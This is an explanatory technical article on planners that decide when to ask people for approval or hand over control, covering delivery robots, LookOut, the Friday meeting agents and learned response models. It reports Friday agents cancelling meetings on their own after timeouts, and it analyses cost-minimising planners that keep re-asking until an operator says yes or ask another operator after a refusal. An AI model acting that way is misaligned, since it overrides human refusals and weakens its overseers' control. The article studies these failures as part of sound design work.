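# Planning agents that ask for human approval or yield control: modelling people's responses and what they cost

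## The decision a supervised planner faces at each step

Many automated systems plan long sequences of actions while a person keeps some control over them. A delivery robot may need an operator's permission to cross a road, and a software agent may need its user's permission to delete a file. Since the late 1990s, AI researchers have studied how such a system should choose between consulting the person and going ahead. One approach includes the person in the planning problem. The designer gives the planner an estimate of how the person is likely to respond and assigns a cost to the person's time. The planner then searches for the plan with the lowest expected total cost.

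Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, simulated a robot that carries packages across a university campus. At a crosswalk, the robot can detect whether traffic is absent, light or heavy, but it can't measure visibility, which varies between crosswalks. A safe crossing and a dangerous one can therefore look identical in its data, though a person who knows the campus can tell them apart. The robot can ask for permission and wait for the answer, start to cross while a person watches and is ready to step in, cross with nobody watching, or let the person drive. These four options are levels of autonomy, meaning forms of human involvement under which the robot carries out an action. The robot can also avoid the crosswalk by going through a parking lot.

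Companies that run delivery robots already make this choice. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports on a fleet of more than 20 robots in Seoul that covers 99.2% of its distance without human intervention and more than 7,000 kilometres a month autonomously. If that share holds from month to month, people are still involved on roughly 56 kilometres a month. The figure counts distance, so the share of deliveries that need a person at some point could be much higher than 0.8%. Coco Robotics, whose earlier robots relied on remote human drivers, has launched a fully autonomous model, according to Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally*. Coco chose one level of autonomy for the whole product, but a planner can choose a different level at every crossing.

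### States, actions and expected cost

Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of what follows each action, and the costs or rewards. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The expected cost-to-go of a state is the average total cost from that state to the end of the task under a given policy.

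Basich and colleagues use a version called a stochastic shortest path problem. The task has a goal, every action taken before reaching it has a cost, and the best policy reaches the goal at the least expected cost. This is like finding a route on a map, except that an action may lead to any of several places.

A small example with invented numbers, and no person in it yet, shows how the calculation works. The robot stands at a busy kerb. Once the road is clear, it needs 120 seconds to cross and reach the door. The detour through the parking lot takes 170 seconds. Each wait takes 10 seconds, after which the road is clear half the time. Let V be the cost-to-go of waiting until the road clears, meaning the expected time to reach the door. Then V = 10 + 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × V, which gives V = 140 seconds, so the robot should wait. If the road clears only one time in ten, then V = 10 + 0.1 × 120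 + 0.9 × V, which gives V = 220 seconds, so the robot should take the detour. The policy changes even though each wait still takes 10 seconds, because the planner counts all the waits that are likely to follow.

Asking a person adds further costs and uncertainty to this sum, because it takes some of an operator's attention and the operator may say yes or no. To weigh the operator's attention against the robot's delay, the designer has to express both in the same units. Robotics researchers have started to measure the costs on the human side. *AURA* (2026), a study of shared control for sidewalk robots, measures them by the human operation ratio and the number of emergency interventions per 100 metres, over 16 routes totalling about 2.8 kilometres. *CostNav* (2025), a navigation benchmark, includes remote assistance in a delivery robot's economic costs.

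### Four responses and two errors

The planner needs a fixed list of the responses it can register, which the literature calls feedback signals. Approval and disapproval are a yes or a no to an action the agent has proposed but not yet carried out. An override occurs when the person stops or takes over an action already under way, whether or not the agent asked. The fourth signal is no response.

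In the model of Basich and colleagues, approval and disapproval occur only when the robot asks first, while override and no response occur only when a person is supervising. If the supervisor doesn't respond, the robot continues the action. But a request can also go unanswered, since the operator may be busy or the message may never arrive, and the meaning of that silence is much less clear. The designer has to decide whether to treat an unanswered request as a refusal, as permission, or as no information.

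A planner can err by asking too often or by acting alone when a person would have stopped it. Each request takes time and attention, the robot blocks the kerb while it waits, and a reviewer who sees too many requests may stop looking at them closely. Wrong solo crossings tend to be rarer than needless questions but do far more harm. Suppose that a question does as much harm as a 30-second delay, and that a crossing the operator would have stopped does, on average, as much as a 5,000-second delay. If 99 in 100 of the robot's crossings are acceptable, going alone loses the equivalent of 50 seconds on average, so the robot should ask. If 999 in 1,000 are acceptable, the expected loss is 5 seconds, so it should not. The break-even error rate is 0.6%, which means a high success rate alone is not enough to decide whether to ask.

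That arithmetic assumes that the operator stops every bad crossing and never causes one. The assumption is generous, because handing over control removes some errors and introduces others. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* describes two crashes in which delivery robots hit bus shelters. In one, three internal sensors failed at the same time. In the other, poor light made the shelter's glass hard to detect, and a remote operator chose to steer round a post by going through the shelter.

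### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), an early and influential treatment of this choice, describes LookOut, a program that worked on top of Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar system. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the program can start an action. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. Horvitz's team had initially trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. After estimating p, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

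Horvitz assigned a utility, a number between zero and one, to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. The expected utility of an option is the average of its two utilities, weighted by p and 1 − p. If the only options are to act or do nothing, the program should act once p exceeds a threshold:

p* = harm of an unwanted action ÷ (harm of an unwanted action + gain from a wanted one)

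Harm and gain are both measured relative to doing nothing. Asking usually falls between acting and doing nothing. If the user doesn't want help, a question is less annoying than an unwanted appointment. If the user does want help, a question is a little worse than getting it without being asked. The numbers below are again invented.

| | User wants it | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 |
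| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With these values, the program should do nothing while p is below about 29%, ask between 29% and 78%, and act above that. If the user is deep in other work, so that a needless question has a utility of only 0.5 instead of 0.7, the range in which asking is best shrinks at both ends, to between 44% and 71%. At p = 35% the program should now do nothing, and at p = 75% it should act without asking. A program that gives more weight to avoiding interruptions is therefore not always more cautious. Horvitz let users set the utilities or the two thresholds directly, and built a separate model of how long people dwell on a message before they welcome an offer of help.

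If the user did not answer LookOut's question, the animated character that asked it waited for a time that depended on p, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. LookOut treated silence as a no, which was a safe default for a calendar assistant because the user could still open the calendar by hand.

A weakness of the threshold rule is that p* falls towards zero as the gain from a wanted action grows, so a large enough gain would justify acting on very thin evidence that anyone wants the action. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, extend Horvitz's comparison to agents built on large language models, which can stay silent, ask, assist or act. Like Horvitz, they weigh the drawbacks of interrupting and questioning people, but they make authorization a hard limit. The planner cannot choose an action outside the agent's verified permissions, however large the gain,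 although it may be able to request permission. They also count the option to step in later as part of the value of staying silent, which a comparison confined to the present leaves out.

### When nobody replies

LookOut could give up on an unanswered question, but an agent that acts for someone in a group often cannot, because other people are waiting for the decision. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes this problem in a system that the three researchers and their colleagues at the University of Southern California used every day. An agent with adjustable autonomy changes its own level of autonomy as it works, passing decisions to a person or taking them back. Each member of the research group had a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers for the group's seminar. The hardest decision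 Friday regularly faced was whether its user would make it to a meeting on time.

The first version of Friday learned from examples when to decide and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. One Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalized from its training examples. Another reached the time limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Each postponement correctly followed a learned rule, but the agent ignored their cumulative effect, an error that a cost-to-go calculation prevents.

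Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers with deadlines. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, and the agent decides if no answer comes. A sequence can also include a step D, which gains time but carries a penalty, for instance by postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. To value a strategy, the model takes the expected quality of the deciding party's decision at each possible reply time and subtracts the penalties for any postponement and for waiting, which grow with the delay. It then averages the results, weighting each by the probability of a reply at that time.

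The reply times explain why a fixed limit failed. On average, users took five minutes to answer a dialog box on their workstation, an hour to answer a message on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a talk. If the chance of a reply is the same in each minute, as Scerri and colleagues assume, 63% of workstation replies arrive within five minutes, but only 8% of handheld replies and under 0.2% of decisions about talks do. In the last two cases, H(5)A therefore usually leaves the decision to the agent after a five-minute delay.

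The agent should take a decision back from the person once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's judgment over its own. If the chance of a reply stays constant and the losses from waiting do not accelerate, the agent should leave the decision with the person permanently, because the trade-off is the same at every minute. In the meetings problem, the losses did accelerate. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting alone had a value of 14.8 in the model, compared with −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely and 41.9 for asking with a deadline. For a large meeting in which an absent user had only a passive part, asking with a deadline had a value of 14.6, no better than acting alone.

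The working version of Friday solved a Markov decision process with 2,800 states for each meeting. The designers varied the penalties in this model and found that as the penalty for postponing increased, the number of states in which Friday asked rose and then fell. When the penalty is small, mistakes do little harm and the agent can decide alone. When it is very large, the agent can safely rule out postponing. The agent needs the person's input when the penalty is between these extremes. Users could also forbid Friday to act alone in situations they specified, such as the last five minutes before a meeting, much like the hard limits that Tang and colleagues propose.

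The system served ten users and monitored nearly 700 meetings between June and December 2000. Scerri and colleagues report that after the change of method the agents never repeated the earlier catastrophic mistakes. This evidence comes from the designers' own research group and lacks a controlled comparison, but it covers months of daily use. Some users also began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting, a burden that the model had no term for.

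Friday relied heavily on its designers' estimates, including average reply times and the cost of interrupting someone. They also assumed that any answer a user gave was correct. A more general planner has to represent approval, disapproval, override and silence as separate events with separate consequences, as the competence-aware systems of Basich and colleagues do. It also has to learn from experience how likely each one is. Someone has to establish what each costs the person, and the planner then has to work out when a question is worth that cost. Even then, the agent may not accept the answer. A planner that minimises cost treats a refusal as another cost of reaching its goal, and may find that not asking has a lower cost. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), a dissertation on such systems, holds that they must be "both capable and incentivized" to seek help.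 Friday's designers had to supply the capability, but whether a planner also has the incentive depends on how its costs are set and how it interprets a person's refusal.

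## Putting approval, disapproval and override into the planning problem

The competence-aware system of Basich and colleagues gives each of the four feedback signals its own probability and effect on what happens next. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) sets out a fuller version than the 2020 paper. The model has separate parts for the task, the permitted forms of human involvement, and the person.

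### The task, the levels and the person

The domain model is a stochastic shortest path problem that does not include people. Taking action a in state s has cost C(s, a) and leads to state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). For the delivery robot, a state might combine its position with the traffic it detects, and the actions might be to cross, wait or take the detour.

The autonomy model starts from a list of levels, and this robot has four: the human does the action, the robot acts after the human approves, the robot acts under supervision, or the robot acts unsupervised. The autonomy profile, a function κ (kappa), gives the levels the robot may use for each action in each state. The planner searches only among policies that stay within κ, so κ is a hard limit like the one Tang and colleagues propose.

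Basich and colleagues illustrate these limits with a self-driving car. An ethical limit might forbid the car to hand control to a drowsy driver, a legal one might rule out autonomous driving in a school zone, and a technical one might rule it out in snow. Other limits are tentative. The car may at first have to ask before it edges forward without a view of the road, and later gain permission to do so alone. The system does not need to know the reason for a limit. The designers count this as an advantage, because a person can then restrict the car in response to a risk, such as black ice, that the sensors cannot detect.

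The autonomy model also has a cost µ (mu) that depends on the robot's current level of autonomy and the level it used just before. This cost can represent the wait to reach a remote operator or the energy used by more detailed sensing. A small penalty for each change of level discourages the robot from switching back and forth.

The third part, the human feedback model, has four elements:

- Σ (sigma) is the list of feedback signals: approval, disapproval, override and no response.
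- λ (lambda) is the response model. It gives the probability of each signal for a given state, action, level and previous level. The previous level matters because a person who was already watching may, for example, be less likely to override.
- ρ (rho) is the cost to the person. It can include stress and effort as well as time, since making a left turn may be more tiring than watching the car make one.
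- τ (tau) gives the probability of each state in which the robot may end up if the person takes control. An operator who takes over halfway across a road might finish the crossing or bring the robot back to the kerb, and the rest of the trip starts from there.

### One problem with larger states and actions

The planner combines the three parts into one problem. Each state becomes a pair (s, l), where l is the level at which the robot last acted, and each action becomes a pair (a, l′), such as "cross, supervised". With four levels, a task with 100 states and 5 actions grows to 400 states and 20 actions, before κ removes any.

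The level determines what can follow an action. The table gives the probability of arriving in s′ in the version that *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) uses for a delivery robot. The bracket [s′ = s] equals one if s′ is the robot's current state, and zero otherwise.

| Level | Probability of arriving in s′ |
|---|---|
| Done by the human | τ(s, a, s′) |
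| Approved first | λ(approval) × T(s, a, s′) + λ(disapproval) × [s′ = s] |
| Supervised | λ(no response) × T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) × τ(s, a, s′) |
| Unsupervised | T(s, a, s′) |

If the human does the action, the robot ends up wherever the person takes it. If the robot asks for approval and the person agrees, the action runs with its usual transition probabilities; if the person refuses, the robot stays where it is. Under supervision, the action continues unless the person overrides it, in which case the person's transition probabilities replace the robot's. The outcome of an unsupervised action depends only on the transition function T.

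The 2022 version changes two of these rows. An approved action runs under supervision, so the person can still override it. A person may also be able to override an unsupervised action, although the designers expect this to be rare or impossible. Both versions assume that every request gets a yes or a no, so neither covers an unanswered request. A designer who expects some requests to go unanswered would have to add a third term to the "approved first" row, with its own probability and a rule for what the robot does next.

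The cost function combines the three costs, most simply as a weighted sum:

total cost of a step = w₁ × C + w₂ × µ + w₃ × ρ

The weights put the three costs in the same units. In one car simulation, Basich and colleagues set the cost to the person at 10 for driving, 2 for answering a request, 1 for supervising and 0 for an unsupervised action. Turning at an intersection cost 10 and waiting cost 1. These numbers are assumptions, and different ones would produce different plans.

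The best policy then follows from the usual cost-to-go calculation:

V(s, l) = the minimum, over all permitted pairs (a, l′), of [cost of the step + expected V of the next state]

Basich and colleagues define a system's competence for a given action as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected total cost when the planner knows the person's true response probabilities. This avoids an arbitrary threshold for when a robot is good enough to act alone, but it makes competence depend on the overseer as well as the robot. A person who often overrides the robot because they underrate it lowers its competence, even if it drives perfectly. An overseer who approves everything can raise its competence without making its crossings any safer.

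### A worked crossing

As an invented example, suppose the robot is at a kerb. An attempt to cross costs 1, the cost-to-go from the far side is 10, there are no switching costs, and all the weights are 1. The autonomy profile forbids an unsupervised crossing here. Without that limit, crossing alone would total 11, far less than the alternatives, because these numbers leave out the danger that the robot cannot detect.

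| Option | Calculation | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| The human drives | 1 + 6 + 10 | 17 |
| The robot asks first | (1 + 1) ÷ 0.8 + 10 | 12.5 |
| The robot crosses under supervision | 1 + 2.5 + 10 | 13.5 |
| The robot takes the detour | – | 18 |

A request adds 1 to the cost of the attempt, and the operator approves with probability 0.8. If the operator refuses, the robot stays at the kerb and faces the same choice again. The cost-to-go of asking is V = 1 + 1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V, which gives V = 12.5. On average the robot needs 1.25 requests. Each request adds the full 2, which includes the cost of crossing even when the operator refuses, because C depends on the state and the action but not on the answer.

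The 2.5 for supervision might consist of 1 for the operator's attention plus 1.5 for a 15% chance of an override that costs 10. The total of 13.5 is correct if an operator who takes over always finishes the crossing. If the operator always returned the robot to the kerb instead, and the robot then tried again, the total would be 14.1. The planner needs τ to distinguish these cases.

With these values, the robot should ask. If p is the probability of approval, asking totals 2 ÷ p + 10, which equals the 13.5 of a supervised crossing when p is about 0.57. If p is lower, the robot should cross under supervision. If nobody is free to supervise, asking has a lower total than handing over the controls until p falls to about 0.29.

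Details that are easy to overlook can change the ranking. In the 2022 version, someone watches each approved crossing. If watching adds 1 to the total each time, asking comes to 13.5 and is no longer better than supervision.

In the model of Basich and colleagues, asking for approval is useful mainly when the planner cannot predict the person's answer. In their simulations, fixed rules determined the person's responses, apart from some random noise. They note that with a perfect model of those responses, the best level of autonomy was always either full human control or no supervision, never asking for approval or acting under supervision. A planner that can predict a yes has no reason to ask, and one that can predict a no should do something else.

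### Asking until the answer is yes

An approval probability of 0.8 can describe two different operators. An erratic operator approves four in five requests at every crosswalk. A consistent operator approves every request at the four in five crosswalks with a clear view and refuses every request at the others. A robot that cannot measure visibility sees the same approval rate in both cases.

The calculation V = 2 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V is correct for the erratic operator, whose answers are independent draws. It is wrong for the consistent operator, because asking again doesn't change the answer. The planner calculates a 99.2% chance of at least one yes in three requests, but the true chance is 80% however many times the robot asks. At the one crosswalk in five where the operator says no, the robot would keep asking forever.

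Basich and colleagues assume in their delivery-robot paper that a person nearly always gives the same response to the same action in the same state. If the responses look random, they conclude that the robot lacks a feature that the person uses. Their example is a closed door for which the robot receives 50% approvals and 50% disapprovals. Once the robot takes the door's size into account, it finds that the person always approves light doors and always refuses heavy ones. Without that feature, a planner would calculate that getting through any door takes two requests on average, even though the person would refuse every request at a heavy door.

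Basich and colleagues prove that if asking is the only level available and the person refuses every action, no policy reaches the goal. They point out that the designer can guarantee a way to reach it by adding a level at which the human completes the task. That helps when the planner's estimates are right. But a planner that wrongly expects an 80% chance of approval still calculates an expected cost of 12.5 for another request and 17 for human driving, so it never hands over. Learning from the refusals would eventually lower its estimate, but it would do so for every crosswalk that looks the same to the robot, including those where the operator would say yes.

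The published model has some memory because its state includes the level at which the robot last acted. A robot that has just asked and is still at the kerb is therefore in a different state from one that has just driven up unsupervised, and the planner could learn a lower approval probability for the robot that has asked. However, a robot that reached the kerb by an approved crossing of the previous street would be in that same state, even though nobody had refused it. In the car simulation, the car also had to choose a different action after a disapproval, but the transition function does not include this rule.

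Both forms of memory last only one step, so a planner can avoid their effects by waiting. If a wait costs 1 and the robot alternates between asking and waiting, V = 2 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (1 + V), which gives 12.75. This is still the lowest-cost option in the example, so the robot keeps asking and waits between requests.

Penalizing each refusal does not solve the problem either. The car simulation adds a penalty of 3 whenever the person says no. In the crosswalk example, the same penalty raises the total for asking to 13.25 and the break-even approval probability from 57% to 77%. The planner asks in fewer places, but where it does ask, it still plans to repeat the question until the person says yes.

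### What the state has to record

The planner's state needs to record what the person has refused, where, and under what conditions. For a single crossing, one yes-or-no entry is enough, which doubles the number of states. Separate entries for five actions would multiply it by 32, so a designer would probably keep only the refusals that apply at the robot's current location. The response model then has one approval probability for a first request and another for a request after a refusal.

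If the operator is perfectly consistent, the second probability is zero, so the robot needs another option after a no. Starting the same crossing under supervision would be a poor choice, since an operator who has just refused it would probably override it. If the operator drives instead, at a total of 17, asking once and handing over after a no has an expected cost of 2 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 17 = 13.4, slightly below the 13.5 for going straight to supervision. The break-even approval probability is now 79%, compared with 57% without the record. At crosswalks where the approval probability is between those two values, a planner without the record would ask, while a planner with it would choose supervision from the start.

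Real operators also make mistakes, so a second request can sometimes be reasonable. Suppose the operator wants to allow 80% of these crossings but presses the wrong button one time in twenty, independently each time. The first request succeeds 77% of the time, but a request after a refusal succeeds only 21% of the time. Another request costs 2 and a yes saves 7 compared with human driving, so asking again is worthwhile only if the chance of a yes exceeds 29%. Since the chance is only 21%, the robot should accept the first refusal.

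A designer also has to decide when a refusal expires. If the operator refused because of heavy traffic, the robot should be able to ask again when the road is quiet. If the operator refused because the view was blocked, a change in traffic is irrelevant, but a robot that cannot measure visibility may be unable to tell which reason applied. With several operators, the system should record refusals by crossing rather than by operator, so that the planner cannot get round a refusal by asking another operator.

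Later versions of the model add other information about people to the state. Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, criticise the original for treating the human as a "stationary black box oracle". Their state includes each operator's condition, such as busy or tired, and facts about the whole team, such as current demand. In their example, the operator on duty is equally likely to be an expert or an apprentice, and only the expert can steer the robot safely over ice. The original model averages the two into one operator who succeeds about half the time, so the robot avoids the ice even when the expert is available.

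This addition does not solve the repeated-request problem. In Mahmud and colleagues' equations, an operator's condition changes with the same probabilities after a yes as after a no, so it cannot record refusals. They also assume that the planner can observe each operator's condition directly, but "tired" is harder to observe than "busy".

*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) proposes a broader addition, the interaction context, which represents who has the initiative, how the other party may respond, and whether the action is proceeding normally or has moved into recovery. A policy can then account for how a request now will affect the person's engagement later. The paper reports that the result is still a Markov decision process, so standard methods can solve it, but leaves the proofs and experiments to a longer paper. A record of refusals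 would fit into this context, but the designer would have to specify it.

### People as sources of information

An earlier group of models is used to decide when a person should give a robot information it lacks. These models use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot directly see which state it is in. After each action, it receives an observation whose probability depends on the true state. Kaelbling et al. (1998) describe a robot that has a map of a building but whose sensors sometimes make a corridor look like a corner.

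Zhang and Liu explain that when the state is hidden, past actions and observations become relevant because they help the agent estimate it. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation. A policy then gives an action for each belief instead of each state. POMDPs are usually much harder to solve because there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

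In the crosswalk example, visibility is the hidden part of the state. Suppose the robot starts with an 80% belief that the view is clear, and the operator's reports on the view are right nine times in ten. If the operator reports that the view is blocked, the robot's belief in a clear view falls to 31%. In the competence-aware system, by contrast, a refusal leaves the robot's estimate of the crossing unchanged.

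Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2007), in *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, studied a simple case in which the world produces no observations. An oracle, either a human or a very accurate sensor, is available in every state and reveals the exact state for a fixed cost. At each step the agent either acts or consults the oracle, so its belief depends only on what the oracle last revealed and the actions it has taken since. This structure makes the problem far easier to solve than a general POMDP. Their method solved a problem with hundreds of thousands of action-states and vastly outperformed an earlier approximate technique.

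Suppose that crossing has a total cost of 11 when the view is clear and 61 when it is blocked, because of the risk of a collision, and that the detour has a cost of 18. Without asking, the robot takes the detour, since crossing has an average cost of 21. If it can consult the oracle at a cost of 2, its average cost falls to 14.4, because the person's answer lets it cross when the view is clear and take the detour only when the view is blocked.

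The person in this model has no authority over the robot. Suppose the designer underestimates the danger and sets the cost of a crossing with a blocked view at 15. Because that is still less than the detour's cost of 18, the robot would cross whatever the person answered, so it would have no reason to ask. In a competence-aware system with the same mistake, κ could still require approval, and a refusal would still prevent the crossing. A requirement for approval therefore offers some protection against errors in the designer's costs, which the oracular model relies on being right.

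Office workers, unlike an oracle, are sometimes absent or mistaken. In *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) therefore modelled a robot that asks people in nearby offices for its location. They call these people observation providers because the workers can tell the robot where it is but do not direct its actions. Each person has a fixed place, a probability of answering (availability), a probability that an answer is correct (accuracy), and a cost of being asked. If a person's availability is 0.7 and accuracy is 0.9, a request yields a correct answer 63% of the time, a wrong one 7% of the time and no answer 30% of the time. This model assigns an explicit probability to getting no answer, which the competence-aware system's rule for requests does not.

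The availability figures can change which route the planner chooses. Rosenthal and colleagues surveyed 78 offices in their building and planned a trip through one part of it, on a map of 60 points that included 37 offices. The planner chose a longer route over the shortest one because more people along it were likely to be available to help. This was a calculation from survey data and not a trial with a robot, but it shows how a planner can account for requests for help well before the robot needs to make them.

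The model applies no penalty to a request that nobody answers, on the assumption that it has not bothered anyone. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can therefore take more risks over whom it asks. The assumption is doubtful when a worker hears the robot and decides to ignore it, and the zero penalty also leaves out the robot's own delay. Because an unanswered request carries no penalty and leaves the robot in the same place, nothing in the planner's calculation discourages the robot from asking again until somebody replies.

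The repeated-request problem therefore also appears in this design, in a different form. A standard POMDP treats repeated observations as independent given the state, so a robot can average out sensor noise by taking several readings. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that this doesn't work with people, because asking the same person again won't produce a different observation. If the plan calls for a question and the person is unavailable, their robot takes the best action other than asking. That rule prevents endless requests during the trip, but it doesn't apply during planning, so the planner may still have overvalued the route by counting on repeated requests.

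A person who oversees a robot often provides both information and permission. An operator's refusal should stop the crossing and also lower the robot's belief that crossing is safe, even in a later attempt under supervision. Basich and colleagues identify two obstacles to combining the approaches. First, a robot that has only a belief about its state does not know which state a person's response refers to. Second, it is unclear what competence means for a belief that covers several states, only some of which the robot could handle alone. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* extends the competence-aware system to partially observable problems. Such a planner could represent a blocked view as a hidden state and treat a refusal as evidence of it, provided it does not count a second answer from the same operator as new evidence.

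## Learning how a person will answer a request

The worked crossing example assumed a known probability that the operator says yes. In practice, the robot has to estimate that probability from the answers it collects while it works, and its plan affects which answers it gets.

### Counting answers

The simplest estimator counts the yeses and noes for each action in each situation. Since the first few answers are weak evidence, the designer adds a prior, which takes the form of a few imaginary answers. With a imaginary yeses and b imaginary noes, the estimate is:

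chance of approval = (yeses + a) ÷ (yeses + noes + a + b)

If a and b are both 1, the estimate starts at 50%. After four approvals and one refusal, it is 5 ÷ 7, or 71%. Another approval would raise it to 75%, and another refusal would lower it to 63%. Precision improves slowly. After 8 approvals in 10 requests, the estimate is 75% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and after 80 approvals in 100, it is 79% with a standard deviation of 4 points.

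The prior can determine whether the robot learns anything. In the worked crossing, asking is better than crossing under supervision only if the chance of approval exceeds 57%. A planner that starts at 50% calculates a total of 14 for asking, which is worse than the 13.5 for supervision, so it never asks and never discovers that this operator approves 80% of requests. If the designer starts with four imaginary approvals and one imaginary refusal, the estimate begins at 80% and the robot asks. If the operator then refuses every request, two refusals bring the estimate down to the break-even point, so the optimistic prior does little harm. An optimistic prior about overrides would be riskier, because the robot would test it by driving into the road.

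Keeping a separate count for each situation also requires many answers. A robot that distinguishes three levels of traffic at 20 crosswalks has 60 situations, and getting ten answers in each would take 600 requests. Most designs therefore share evidence between similar situations. Basich and colleagues' delivery-robot paper uses a statistical model that adds up the effects of single features, such as traffic, and of pairs of features, so an answer at one crosswalk changes the prediction at similar ones.

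### Labels that may be wrong

A count of answers estimates how often the person says yes, which is not the same as how often the action is right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat each yes or no as noisy evidence about the action itself. They assume that the person knows the right answer, but that each label reaches the agent correctly only with probability C. Let Δ be the number of yeses minus the number of noes. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong before any labels arrived, then:

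P(action is right) = C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and two more yeses than noes, the probability that the action is right is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Each yes multiplies the odds that the action is right by C ÷ (1 − C), which is 4 here, and each no divides them by 4.

The chance that the next answer will be a yes is 76%, lower than the 94% chance that the action is right, because the person mislabels even a right action one time in five. A planner can use the 76% in its response model to estimate how many requests the robot will make, and the 94% when considering whether to act without asking.

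The formula depends only on the difference between the number of yeses and the number of noes, so 12 yeses and 10 noes also give 94%, whereas the counting estimator gives 54%. A person whose labels are right 80% of the time would rarely produce such an even split, so the split suggests that C is too high or that the agent is treating two different situations as one.

Griffith and colleagues tested the method on agents that learned simplified versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger while a simulated teacher labelled their moves. The agent multiplies the probabilities from the labels by those from its own experience of the game. If experience gives odds of 4 to 1 against a move and the labels give 16 to 1 in favour, the combined odds are 4 to 1 in favour. With a teacher who labelled every move correctly, the method closed 77% of the gap between learning alone and the maximum score in Pac-Man,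 compared with 58% for the best of three rival methods. When the teacher labelled only one move in ten, the method gave no benefit in Pac-Man.

The designer has to estimate C, the probability that the teacher's feedback is correct. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the agent nearly ignore its teacher. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, and Griffith and colleagues advise slightly overestimating C. Overestimating is riskier at a road crossing than in a game, because an operator may press the wrong button, and with C = 1 a single yes makes the agent certain that the action is right.

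Cederborg, Grover and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 people, who labelled moves in recorded games (*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, 2015). With C set at 0.7, agents that learned from these labels averaged 462 points on one board, compared with 444 with a simulated teacher and 426 with no teacher. People accepted several ways to win, whereas the simulated teacher knew only one and marked other good moves as wrong.

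The participants gave no label for about 30% of moves. Agents learned faster when they counted silence as approval, even when the researchers had told participants that Pac-Man would take silence as criticism. But the recorded moves were mostly better than random ones, so labelling every move "good" also worked better than labelling every move "bad". The result therefore gives little support for treating an unanswered request as permission.

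The formula also assumes that a person's mistakes are independent. With C = 0.8, five yeses and no noes give a 99.9% chance that the action is right. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. If an operator wrongly believes that a crosswalk has a clear view, four more yeses add almost nothing to the first, and the chance that crossing is right stays near 80%. Approvals given out of habit inflate the estimate in the same way.

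### Permission to try a freer level

The robot cannot learn from answers to its requests how often the operator would override a supervised crossing. It can learn this only by crossing under supervision, which its autonomy profile may forbid. Basich and colleagues therefore propose gated exploration, in which the system must get a person's permission before it tries an autonomy level that the profile doesn't yet allow.

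The system occasionally considers switching to a level next to its current one, and is more likely to pick a neighbour with a lower expected cost. In the worked crossing, a robot that asks first has two neighbouring levels: human driving, with a total cost of 17, and supervised crossing, with a total of 13.5. The rule weights each level by e raised to minus its cost, so the robot would pick supervision about 33 times as often. If the profile forbids that level, the robot asks the person to change the profile. Unlike a yes to an ordinary request, a yes to this one also applies to later crossings, so a mistaken yes does more damage.

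The designer must also choose the initial profile. A very strict one may prevent the system from ever reaching the best policy, and a very loose one lets it act at unsafe levels of autonomy while it learns. Basich and colleagues recommend strict limits where a failure would be serious, such as near pedestrians, and looser ones elsewhere.

They prove that a system with gated exploration converges to level-optimality. This means that in every state it eventually uses the level with the lowest expected cost, given the person's true response probabilities. The theorem depends on four assumptions:

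- The person almost always gives the same response to the same query.
- The person's response probabilities stay fixed over time and depend only on the current state, action and levels.
- The system keeps encountering every combination of state and action, and its estimates settle on the true probabilities.
- A chain of neighbouring levels connects the initial profile to the best level, and the person is willing to permit every level in the chain.

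In the 2020 proof, the expected value of one more answer falls to zero as the estimates approach the true probabilities. Exploration also always has some chance of moving the system one level along the chain, so the system eventually reaches the best level and stays there. The proof assumes that the estimates converge. Mahmud and colleagues later derived this convergence from the law of large numbers, assuming each response is an independent draw from the true probabilities.

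The fourth assumption rules out some plausible overseers. An operator might be willing to let the robot cross alone but unwilling to spend time watching it. Since the robot moves through the levels in order, one at a time, it would never get from asking to crossing alone.

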